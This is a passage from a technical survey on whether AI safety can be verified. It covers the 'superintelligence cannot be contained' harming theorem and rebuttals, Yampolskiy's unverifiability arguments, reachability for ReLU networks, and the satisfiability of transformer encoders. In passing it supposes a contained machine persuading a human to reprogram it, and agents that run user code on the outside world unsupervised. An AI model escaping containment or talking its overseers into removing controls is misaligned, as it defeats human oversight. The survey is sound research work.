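    if detect(cv) = no:
        infect another program
```

If `detect` returns yes, `cv` infects nothing, so it is not a virus and `detect` is wrong. If `detect` returns no, `cv` infects another program, so it is a virus and `detect` is wrong again.

Cohen's proof is diagonal, like the one with `twist`, whereas the proof with `HaltHarm` is a reduction and puts no checker inside the program. Cohen's program has to be able to run the detector, so his proof might not apply if the detector is secret. The reduction would still apply, even if the program has never had access to the checker. Franco and Gershenson prove their result both ways. Their diagonal version takes any procedure for predicting whether an AI agent is safe and constructs an agent that runs the procedure on its own description. If the prediction is "safe", the agent runs a dangerous program, and if it is "unsafe", the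 agent runs a harmless one.

Cohen noted that, despite his result, a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. If a virus writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects, a modified run command can check for that line and refuse to run the file. An attacker who knows this can change the mark to 123456. Cohen expected a contest between evolving viruses and evolving defences, and suggested that users might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

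He also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, but found the same problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only on certain inputs, so judging its behaviour requires judging those inputs by their appearance.

### Recognising a superintelligent machine

In a separate section of the published version, Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that we "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine displays superintelligence. Two of the researchers belonged to the Max Planck Society, which announced in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the team had demonstrated this.

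The paper states that Rice's theorem covers any nontrivial property of a Turing machine, but the theorem covers only semantic properties. A definition of superintelligence that takes speed into account is not semantic, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Even if superintelligence were a semantic property, the theorem would rule out only an algorithm that classifies every machine correctly. People could still recognise a particular superintelligent machine by its work. For example, if solving every problem on some finite list were enough to qualify, running a machine that can solve them all would eventually confirm that it qualifies.

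*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers machines that must not reveal classified information, and argues that a secure definition of containment has to include a condition that makes the property syntactic. Its undecidability would then not follow from Rice's theorem. This objection does not affect the harming theorem, which is proved by a direct reduction without Rice's theorem. The paper's main reason for still expecting containment to be undecidable is that a contained machine might persuade a human to reprogram it. That is a reason to doubt that containment would last, but it does not affect whether an algorithm could decide containment.

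### Being able to run any program

The harming theorem concerns `HaltHarm`, which is not a superintelligence. To extend the result to one, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program $R$ can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include all of that machine's inputs, and that its language contains the operation `HarmHumans()`. They infer that a superintelligent machine is in effect a superset of the Turing machines, and that containing it is therefore incomputable. Haider makes the same inference in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, arguing that because $R$'s behaviour is at least as complex as any Turing machine's, nobody can decide whether $R$ will act harmfully.

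The inference is not valid. An interpreter could run any program it receives and write the result in a fixed code of 0s and 1s. It would be universal, since anyone could decode the result, but it would never output the forbidden word. An algorithm that always answers "clean" would therefore be right about this interpreter on every input. The proof of the harming theorem also assumes that any Turing machine can run in isolation without harming anyone. Including `HarmHumans()` in $R$'s language does not make the inference valid, since a program need not use every operation of the language it is written in.

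To show that harm is undecidable for a given system $S$, one needs a computable way of turning each pair $(T, I)$ into an input on which $S$ harms people exactly when $T$ stops on $I$. The obvious way to meet this condition is for $S$ to run $T$ on $I$ for as long as it takes, do no harm in the meantime, and harm people once $T$ stops. `HaltHarm` is built to do this. A system that abandons every computation after a day doesn't do this, and neither does one that just runs $T$ and reports the result. The proof therefore needs a premise about what $S$ does with its inputs, and it isn't enough that $S$ can run any program.

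Franco and Gershenson describe an AI agent that does meet the condition. They define an agent as a language model coupled to a computer on which it can run programs. Their *relay* agent runs a program $p$ on the user's input and, if $p$ stops, runs a dangerous program $q$. If $p$ is a universal machine and not itself dangerous, no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe. They conclude that the impossibility lies in the programs and "not necessarily on the agent". But the relay is unsafe because of its fixed rule of running $q$ next. Replacing $q$ with a harmless program makes the relay safe on every input, although $p$ is still universal.

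The stronger premise may still be nearly true of some real systems. Franco and Gershenson point out that current agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct human supervision. If an agent runs whatever code its users supply and lets that code act on the outside world, predicting what the agent will do is as hard as predicting what the code will do.

### Verifying a program one has chosen

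The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the published paper in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* makes two objections. The first is that engineers want to verify particular programs, while Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have formally verified far larger programs, including an operating system.

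This objection is not enough by itself, because `HaltHarm` is also a particular program. A publicly released AI system may receive any of infinitely many inputs, and for some programs no algorithm can sort the safe inputs from the unsafe ones.

CSER's second objection, which covers this case, is that designers need not build a system that runs arbitrary subroutines, even if they want it to surpass people at every task that people routinely face. Those tasks are not arbitrary, and a capable system would run the subroutines that help with them. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man working under strict discipline with something to write on is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that we don't call people unpredictable in principle for this reason, since they have reasons for choosing which procedures to carry out. Turing's condition of strict discipline supports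 the reply, because the man is universal only while he follows whatever instructions he receives. Someone who can work through any program by hand need not commit a crime when the program stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that verifying restricted classes of programs would not help here. They write that a superintelligence would have to be programmed in a Turing-complete language, one that can express every algorithm, and take the state of the world as its input, because otherwise it could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. But simple programs can also be written in such languages, and a thermostat also takes its input from the world. A large input makes a program hard to predict in the sense the proof requires only if the program treats parts of that input as instructions.

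They also compare the problem to finding *busy beavers*, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, about forty machines with only five states remained unsolved, and they thought a superintelligent machine with far more states would be harder still. However, size is a poor guide to difficulty, since even a million-line program is easy to certify as clean if it ends with an output filter. The five-state machines were also particular cases that people could work on one by one, which is how an online collaboration settled them in 2024.

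In its reply, CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a major source of risk. It does not claim that AI systems will be predictable in practice.

### Yampolskiy's case for pessimism

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts much of this reply but is still pessimistic. He introduced the term *unverifiability* in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), which studies verifiers of every kind, including programs, people, communities and superintelligences. The term covers limits on checking mathematical proofs, software and AI systems. It is broader than undecidability, so a system may be unverifiable in his sense even if no theorem shows that its safety is undecidable.

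In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can test arbitrary programs for safety. He agrees that, in theory, designers don't have to deal with an arbitrary program and can build a particular AI with the safety properties they want. He gives a noughts-and-crosses program as an example of one that people can fully verify. But he doubts that the first general AI will come from people who design it for safety. A leading machine learning conference draws over 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there perhaps 100, so he estimates that about 1% of researchers are concerned with safety. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving about 91% for "an arbitrary AI".

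Workshop attendance is a crude measure of who will build what. The argument also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". In the theorem, it means that the checker must handle every program, including any written to defeat it. An AI whose developers ignored safety is still one program, and the theorem doesn't show that its safety can't be proved. It may well be too complicated to verify in practice. That is a serious worry, but the claim needs evidence about how developers build such systems.

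Another of his arguments resembles the liar paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it cannot obey the order without disobeying it. This shows that no system can carry out every order, but a system can be harmless without doing so. His pessimism rests more on his view that anything short of complete safety is insufficient, because a superintelligence could end humanity. He sees no proof that complete safety is possible. Without such a proof, the question remains open, and the harming theorem doesn't settle it.

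Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to define Yampolskiy's term precisely. The preprint argues that a truly general AI must be Turing-complete and able to modify itself, so no algorithm can certify its safety. The argument from Turing-completeness again infers what a system will do from what it can compute. Self-modification adds a difficulty, because a certificate for today's program may not hold after the program rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This too is a result about self-modifying programs as a class, and designers could choose one that cannot rewrite the part that keeps it safe.

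## Neural networks run once and run repeatedly

A neural network that runs once does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so it can't wait for a Turing machine to halt and then do something harmful, as the program in the harming theorem does. For the most common type of network, an algorithm can determine exactly whether a bad output is possible, though it may take a very long time. The problem gets harder when the network runs repeatedly on its own output, and it becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of runs.

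A network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. Many networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The *width* of a network is the number of neurons in its largest layer, and its *depth* is the number of layers.

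### Reachability and robustness

The *reachability* problem is to decide whether a network $N$ has an output $N(x)$ in a given region for some input $x$ in a given box. The box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and linear inequalities describe the region. If the region contains the outputs that a designer wants to rule out, the answer "no" means that no input in the box produces any of them. Testing individual inputs could not establish this, since a box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs.

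Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that robustness to small input changes is a case of reachability. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits by scoring each of the ten digits and choosing the highest score. Suppose also that it correctly reads an image as a 7, and that the brightness of each pixel can change by up to 0.01. The possible altered images form a box. The network might misread one of them as a 1 only if the score for 1 is at least the score for 7. This condition is a linear inequality, so it describes a region of possible scores. The reachability question is whether any image in the box produces scores in that region. If the answer is no for each of the nine wrong digits, no change of that size alters the reading.

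Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, expresses fairness in a similar way. Two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature, such as gender, should get the same decision, and a verifier can check this by running two copies of the network side by side. But he notes that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. A verifier can therefore show that a classifier is robust without showing that it labels pictures correctly.

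### One pass through a ReLU network

A small network from Bollig's lecture notes computes the larger of two numbers:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether the output can reach 1.5. Each neuron is either on and passes its sum through unchanged, or off and gives 0. Because $x_2$ is never negative, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ equals $x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ equals 0. Only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ can be either on or off. If it is on, the output is $(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$, and if it is off, the output is $x_2$. Both are at most 1, so the output cannot reach 1.5.

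This method works for every ReLU network. A network with $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ patterns of on and off. Within one pattern, the output is a linear formula in the inputs, and the conditions for the pattern to occur are linear inequalities. Efficient algorithms for solving linear inequalities can therefore find an input in the box that fits the pattern and gives an output in the region, or show that none exists. Checking every pattern decides reachability, but a network with 300 neurons can have $2^{300}$ patterns.

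Reachability for one pass is in NP, because anyone who knows the right pattern can prove the answer "yes" by solving one system. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP. Bollig proves this by a reduction from the satisfiability of logical formulas. Take a formula that requires several clauses such as "A or B or C" to be true together. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "A or B or C", the network computes

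$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a clause contains "not C", the network uses $1 - c$ in place of $c$. It then adds up the results, so with $k$ clauses the sum is $k$ exactly when every clause is true.

Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would spoil this, so the network has a further output for each input $r$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - r) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

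This is 0 only if $r$ is 0 or 1. Suppose the region consists of the outputs in which the sum is $k$ and all the further outputs are 0. Then some input in the box reaches the region exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that reachability for one pass through a neural network is NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete for networks of width 4, provided they can be deep. It is easy at width 1, and its complexity at width 2 is an open question.

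A safety engineer hopes for a "no", which, unlike a "yes", has no known short proof in general. Exact verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN can still handle many networks, because they avoid examining most of the patterns. A typical verifier first calculates bounds for each neuron. In the example above, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so its ReLU is at most 1. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is also at most 1, the output is at most 2. This bound is correct, but too loose to exclude 1.5. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ either on or off, and finds that the output is at most 1 in each.

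A verifier that stopped after the first bound would be sound but incomplete. Splitting makes it complete, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Only *unstable* neurons, those that can be either on or off within the box, need splitting. Bournez and colleagues write that the number of unstable neurons determines how much computation complete verifiers need in practice. Few neurons are unstable within a small box, so checking robustness to tiny changes is often much easier than the worst case.

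### Running a network on its own output

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times, and each action affects its next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version in which a network $N$ takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. Let $N^{[t]}(x)$ be the result after $t$ runs starting from $x$. The question is now whether $N^{[t]}(x)$ lies in the region for some $x$ in the box and some $t$ up to a limit $T$.

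For ReLU networks of width 4, the answer depends on the limit:

- If $T$ is written in unary, as a row of strokes, the problem is NP-complete. One can stack $T$ copies of the network into a single deep network and treat the question as one pass.
- If $T$ is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no feasible algorithm exists. The stacked network could be exponentially deep compared with the length of the question.
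- With no limit, the problem is undecidable. It is still semi-decidable, because if any input reaches the region, one with rational coordinates does. A procedure can try all rational inputs for more and more runs. By Post's observation, no procedure can confirm in the same way that the region is out of reach.

The forbidden-word question has the same three levels because the proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, so a limit on the network's runs acts as a limit on the machine's steps. The level also depends on whether the input can vary. For a Turing machine with a fixed input and a step limit written in binary, the corresponding question needs only deterministic exponential time, because one can run the machine up to the limit and check the result.

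### A tape in the digits of a number

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but the network passes only four numbers from one run to the next. The proof therefore stores the tape in the digits of a number, a method that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1991. Binary digits would not work because $0.0111\ldots$ and $0.1$ are equal in binary, so two different tapes would share one number. The first digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, which a ReLU network cannot compute because its output changes continuously with its input.

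Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Take the tape that begins 101 and continues with 0s for ever. Its digits are 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which gives

$$x = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} + \frac{1}{256} + \frac{1}{1024} + \cdots = \frac{83}{96}.$$

A number whose first digit is 1 lies between $\frac14$ and $\frac12$, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between $\frac34$ and 1. Because of the gap between the two ranges, a continuous function can read the digit:

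$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{3}{4}).$$

For $x = \frac{83}{96}$ this gives 3, so the first symbol is 1. To remove that symbol, the network computes $4x - 3 = \frac{11}{24}$, which lies between $\frac14$ and $\frac12$, so the next symbol is 0. Then $4 \cdot \frac{11}{24} - 1 = \frac56$, so the third symbol is 1. The next step gives $4 \cdot \frac56 - 3 = \frac13$, which is $0.111\ldots$ in base 4 and stands for the endless 0s. To put a digit $d$ in front of a number $y$, the network computes $(y + d)/4$.

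The network's first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, and the second holds the tape to the right. Moving the head shifts a digit from the front of one number to the front of the other. A few extra digits at the start of the second coordinate record the machine's state, and the third coordinate is working space. Because the machine has finitely many combinations of state and symbol, a fixed network can handle all of them. The region contains the points whose state digits encode the accepting state.

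### What the fourth coordinate certifies

The other three coordinates are enough to simulate a machine if the network starts from a correct encoding. But a box also contains numbers that encode no tape, such as $\frac18$, which is $0.02$ in base 4. The simulation could do anything on such an input, and might reach the region for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network can't first convert every input in the box to a correct encoding, because the correct encodings have gaps between them everywhere. A continuous function from the box to the correct encodings must therefore send the whole box to a single point.

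Instead, the network uses the fourth coordinate to record errors. The coordinate starts at 0. Before each step, the network checks the first digit of each half of the tape by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 4x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \left|4x - \tfrac{5}{2}\right|\right),$$

which is 0 if the first digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise, apart from boundary values such as $\frac12$, which have two expansions. It also checks the state digits. The fourth coordinate then becomes the largest of these errors or keeps its old value, whichever is greater, so it never decreases. If the first coordinate starts at $\frac18$, the error is $\frac12$, and the fourth coordinate is at least $\frac12$ from then on. The region requires the fourth coordinate to be 0, so this input never reaches it.

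A value of 0 means that every digit the machine has read so far was a proper symbol. The unread digits may still include a 2, but this does no harm, because replacing all the unread digits with 1s would give a correct encoding on which the machine does the same thing up to that point.

The fourth coordinate matters when the question is about a whole box. The undecidability proof uses a box containing only one correctly encoded point, so no error occurs and a network of width 3 would be enough. If the network simulates a universal machine, its weights can stay the same for all cases. No algorithm can then determine which starting points lead this network to the region, just as no algorithm can determine which inputs to `HaltHarm` lead to harm.

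These networks are built to simulate Turing machines, which a trained controller may not do. Removing a symbol multiplies a number by 4, so the construction needs a network that can greatly magnify small differences between inputs. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability with a limit on runs would be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but have not proved it. They also acknowledge that their worst-case results do not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

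### Recurrent networks that read sequences

Dantsin and Wolpert proved that Rice's theorem also holds for recurrent networks, but their model is much more powerful than a fixed set of neurons. It has an unlimited row of registers, each empty or holding a whole number of any size. It represents fractions exactly by storing the sign, numerator and denominator separately. It also has a finite list of instructions. Some do network arithmetic, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix or applying ReLU. The others come from the *abacus*, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, and they set a register to zero, add or subtract one, jump to another instruction, or halt.

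Dantsin and Wolpert translate ordinary programs into such machines using only the abacus instructions, not the network arithmetic. The theorem therefore holds because the model contains a general-purpose computer. It does not imply that any property is undecidable for networks without those instructions.

They also define robustness differently from the definition above, calling a network robust if the function it computes is continuous, so that small enough changes to the input have arbitrarily small effects on the output. Their machines can compute discontinuous functions because they can jump to different instructions on nearby inputs. One pass through a ReLU network always computes a continuous function, so it is always robust in their sense and the question is trivial. The question about a box is still hard, because it fixes how far the input may change and which outputs are unacceptable.

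Bollig proves undecidability for a more realistic model, a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons that reads one symbol at a time and finally produces a score between 0 and 1. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some string scores at least $\frac12$. The reduction starts from probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. Whether some string brings such an automaton to an accepting state with probability at least $\frac12$ is undecidable. A network can track the probability of each state, because each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones, and ReLU can set the sums for other symbols to zero.

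This network stops at the end of every string, but there are infinitely many strings to check. If the strings had a maximum length, one could check them all.

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues found a similar pattern for recurrent networks that predict the next symbol of a text, in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017). Siegelmann and Sontag had built a network with 886 neurons that could simulate any Turing machine, but it needed time to compute after its input had ended. Chen and colleagues' networks stop as soon as the string ends and assign each string a probability. Finding the most probable string is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, because one can list strings until the remaining probability is smaller than that of the best string so far. Even then, the most probable string may be longer than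 any computable bound. If its length must be polynomial, the problem is NP-complete.

### Tanh, sigmoid and the exponential function

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function, such as tanh or the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z)$. Nobody knows whether exact verification of these networks is decidable. Trying every pattern fails because the formulas involve exponentials and are no longer linear. A computer can calculate a given output to any number of decimal places. If the output is not on the boundary of the region, enough decimal places will show that, but no number of them will show that it is exactly on the boundary.

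The problem is connected to an open question from the logician Alfred Tarski. He proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for all" and "there is". He then asked whether this is still true when statements can also use the exponential function. If the answer is yes, exact verification with sigmoid and tanh is decidable, because one can translate the network into such a statement. For example, $y = \sigma(z)$ becomes $y(1 + e^z) = e^z$. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

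Bollig also presents a result in the other direction. It concerns networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a function called NLReLU, which is $\ln(1 + z)$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. Statements about these networks can express logarithms. For $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln r = \sigma^{-1}(r) - 2\tanh^{-1}(r) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(r).$$

Logarithms can be used to define exponentials, and the two together define multiplication, since $xy = e^{\ln x + \ln y}$ for positive numbers. If an algorithm could decide every statement about such networks, the answer to Tarski's question would therefore be yes. But these statements can combine "for all" and "there is" in any way, whereas reachability is only about whether a suitable input exists. Reachability for networks that use only tanh might therefore be decidable even if the answer is no.

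Allowing a small tolerance $\delta$ avoids the problem. In Bournez and colleagues' version, a verifier must answer yes if some output comes within $\delta$ of the region, and no if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. One can check a proposed input without an exact comparison by computing its output with an error of at most $\delta/4$ and seeing whether the result is within $3\delta/2$ of the region.

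With this tolerance, one-pass reachability is NP-complete at width 6 for sigmoid, tanh and many other activation functions. The two extra neurons imitate ReLU while the other four carry the stored values. The result does not cover softmax or attention, which transformers use.

A verifier with this tolerance is still sound. If a network can produce an output inside the region, that output is within $\delta$ of it, so the verifier must answer yes and never certifies the network. The verifier may fail to certify a safe network, but only if some output comes within $2\delta$ of the region.

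### How much precision the proofs need

The undecidability result for width 4 depends on unlimited precision. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, and each base-4 digit uses two of them, so one number can hold about 26 tape symbols. Rounding errors also grow, from $\varepsilon$ to about $4^k\varepsilon$ after the network removes $k$ symbols, so after 26 removals an error in the last place is about as large as the first digit. With 64 bits per coordinate, the four coordinates can take at most $2^{256}$ combinations of values, so reachability is decidable in principle.

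For the results with a limit on runs, the precision needed is finite but grows with the limit. Simulating $T$ steps takes about $T$ digits. That is manageable if $T$ is written as a row of strokes, but exponential in the length of the question if $T$ is written in binary. The other undecidable problems also involve numbers without a size limit. In Bollig's reduction, the probabilities can need more digits with every symbol, and Chen and colleagues note that a single neuron can store an entire string as one number. Dantsin and Wolpert's registers hold whole numbers of any size.

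Allowing a tolerance in the final answer has a different effect from rounding at every run. If the network starts from a correct encoding and computes exactly, its state digits are always exact. If the digits for the accepting state are chosen suitably, every other state stays a fixed distance from the region. A verifier with a tolerance smaller than that distance would therefore still have to solve the halting problem.

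The hardness of a single pass does not depend on fine precision. Suppose the region in the satisfiability reduction allows each output an error of 0.1. Every input must then lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 makes some clause false, that clause contributes at most 0.3 to the sum, so the sum falls short of $k$ by at least 0.7. An input that reaches the enlarged region therefore still gives a satisfying assignment. The question about one run remains NP-hard even with rounded arithmetic, although rounding makes the question about endless runs decidable.

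## Transformers and agents built on language models

Language models are built from *transformers*, networks that directly relate every part of a text to every other part. For the idealised transformers studied in theoretical work, no algorithm can always decide whether some text triggers a given output, even though the network always stops. If the network's numbers have fixed precision, the question becomes decidable. It can become undecidable again when a program calls the model repeatedly and stores its replies, as AI agents do.

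### How an encoder classifies a text

A transformer *encoder*, in the form discussed here, reads a text and accepts or rejects it. It first turns each symbol into a *vector*, a list of numbers that usually also depends on the symbol's position. A fixed number of layers then update these vectors. In each layer, *attention heads* let every position collect information from the others. For position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. A small ReLU network combines this average with the old vector at $i$. After the last layer, the encoder uses the vector at the final position to accept or reject the text. Practical models turn scores into weights with *softmax*, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often use *hardmax*, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with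 the highest score.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any text. Many verification tasks include this problem. For example, if an encoder should accept a file only when every key in it is followed by a value, then it is correct exactly when it accepts no text that breaks this rule. The satisfiability problem is semi-decidable, because one can run the encoder on every text in turn until it accepts one.

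### An encoder that checks a tiling

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove the problem undecidable by a reduction from a tiling puzzle. The puzzle has finitely many types of tile, and rules for which types may be neighbours in a row or in a column. The tiles form a triangle, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, and so on. The question is whether some triangle, of any size, follows the rules, starts with a given tile and ends with another given tile. No algorithm can decide this, because the rows can represent a Turing machine's tape at successive steps. The rules can be set to allow only the changes in the machine's table, so that the final tile can appear only if the machine stops.

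The encoder reads a text listing the tiles row by row, and accepts it if the tiling is correct. Counting from 0, the tile in row $r$ and column $c$ is at place $r(r+1)/2 + c$, and its neighbour in the next row is $r + 1$ places later. For example, the tile in row 2 and column 1 is at place 4, and its neighbour is at place 7. The vector for place $p$ contains both $p$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \cdots + p$. These sums are the places where rows begin, so two layers can compute the row and column of every tile. In the third layer, three heads look up the previous tile, the next tile and the neighbour in the next row, and ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the final position.

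An attention head can look up position $t$ by giving each position $j$ the score $-|t - j|$, which is highest when $j = t$. Hardmax then puts all the weight on position $t$.

The proof therefore uses position numbers that keep growing, a ReLU network inside the scoring, hardmax, and texts of unlimited length. It needs much less precision than the recurrent networks that store a whole tape in the digits of one number. The numbers grow only polynomially with the text length $n$, so the problem is still undecidable when the number of bits is proportional to $\log n$. A 64-bit integer can hold the sums for texts of about six billion symbols.

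### Undecidability from counting alone

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the problem is also undecidable with softmax. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that it is, even for encoders with only two attention layers and no information about positions. Such an encoder can count the symbols before the end of the text but cannot detect their order.

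If all scores are equal, softmax gives a plain average. Let a text of length $N$, including an end marker, contain $a$ copies of the letter A and $b$ copies of B. Averaging once can give every position the fraction $b/N$. A ReLU network can keep this number at the positions that hold an A and replace it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives

$$\frac{a}{N} \cdot \frac{b}{N},$$

so the encoder can multiply two counts. The end marker occurs once and has the fraction $1/N$, which lets the encoder compare $ab/N^2$ with $c/N^2$ and so test whether $ab = c$.

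Hilbert's tenth problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. One can break any polynomial equation into additions and multiplications of letter counts, with extra letters for the intermediate results. An encoder can then accept exactly the texts whose letter counts solve the equation, so deciding whether it accepts at least one text would decide whether the equation has a solution.

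### What fixed precision changes

These constructions fail on long texts if every number has a fixed number of bits, because position numbers eventually repeat or stop growing, and fractions such as $1/N$ eventually round to zero.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that this makes the problem decidable. They prove that if the position information repeats with some period, an encoder that accepts at least one text accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a fixed power of the encoder's size. The encoder can distinguish only finitely many situations, so any longer text contains a stretch that one can cut out without changing whether the encoder accepts it. The stretch's length must be a multiple of the period so that the remaining symbols keep the same position information. An algorithm can therefore try every text up to that length, and the problem is in NEXP.

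It is unknown whether these encoders are also NEXP-hard to check. The obvious reduction needs an encoder that rejects every text above an exponentially large length. Such an encoder seems to need an equally long period, which counts towards its size. If the only limit on the position information is the fixed number of bits, the problem is still decidable but NEXP-hard, so it has no feasible algorithm.

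Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, even for the idealised encoders. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, as it was for repeated runs of a ReLU network.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (*Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025) studied encoders whose heads each select a single position and may be *masked*, meaning restricted to earlier positions. Deciding whether such an encoder accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXP. Deciding whether two such encoders accept the same texts is equally hard. Both results also hold for fixed precision, provided the arithmetic is always done in the same order.

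In the proof, the encoder checks a counter. For example, the text can list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a tile and a separator. At each separator, a head looks back to the previous separator and checks that the number has increased by one. When the count restarts at 0000, a new row of tiles begins, and a head can find the tile in the same column of the previous row by finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the same number. Four digits give 16 columns, and $n$ digits give $2^n$. Using rows of this width, Bergsträßer and colleagues build encoders of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. The exponential bound of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange is for encoders without masking, so the two results are consistent.

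Small design changes therefore matter a great deal. If the heads look only at earlier positions and always choose the earliest of those with the highest score, the problem is in NEXP again. An overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), similarly concludes that what transformers can do depends critically on depth, width, precision, position information and input length. All these bounds are discouraging in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that tools for verifying ordinary feed-forward networks have made substantial progress, while transformers are still largely out of reach.

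### Intermediate text and external memory

A language model is a transformer that assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, a program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. We assume for now that the program always chooses the most probable token. The model can then record intermediate work in its own text, such as each step of a Turing machine it is simulating. Many papers conclude that transformers are Turing-complete.

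Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs let the *context window*, the amount of text the model can read at once, grow with the input or the calculation. Most also let the precision grow. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so in their view these proofs describe a family of models that includes larger ones for longer tasks. A growing window is an idealisation much like Turing's unlimited tape, so the theorems are still informative, but they don't apply to a model whose window is fixed.

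Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single fixed-precision transformer, even with an unlimited context window, can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however much intermediate text it writes. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different values, but rounding stops the model from telling very long ones apart. They write that it is an open question whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete without further assumptions.

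A fixed model therefore needs memory outside its window. Cui and colleagues show that its power depends on what the surrounding program does when the text no longer fits:

- The program may replace old text with a short summary, as the compacting commands of coding agents do. The whole system then has a constant amount of memory, apart from the input it has yet to read, and is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It can't even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal.
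- The program may treat the text as a queue. The model reads the first few tokens, and the program then deletes the first token and adds the new one at the end. The text never gets longer, so the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input.
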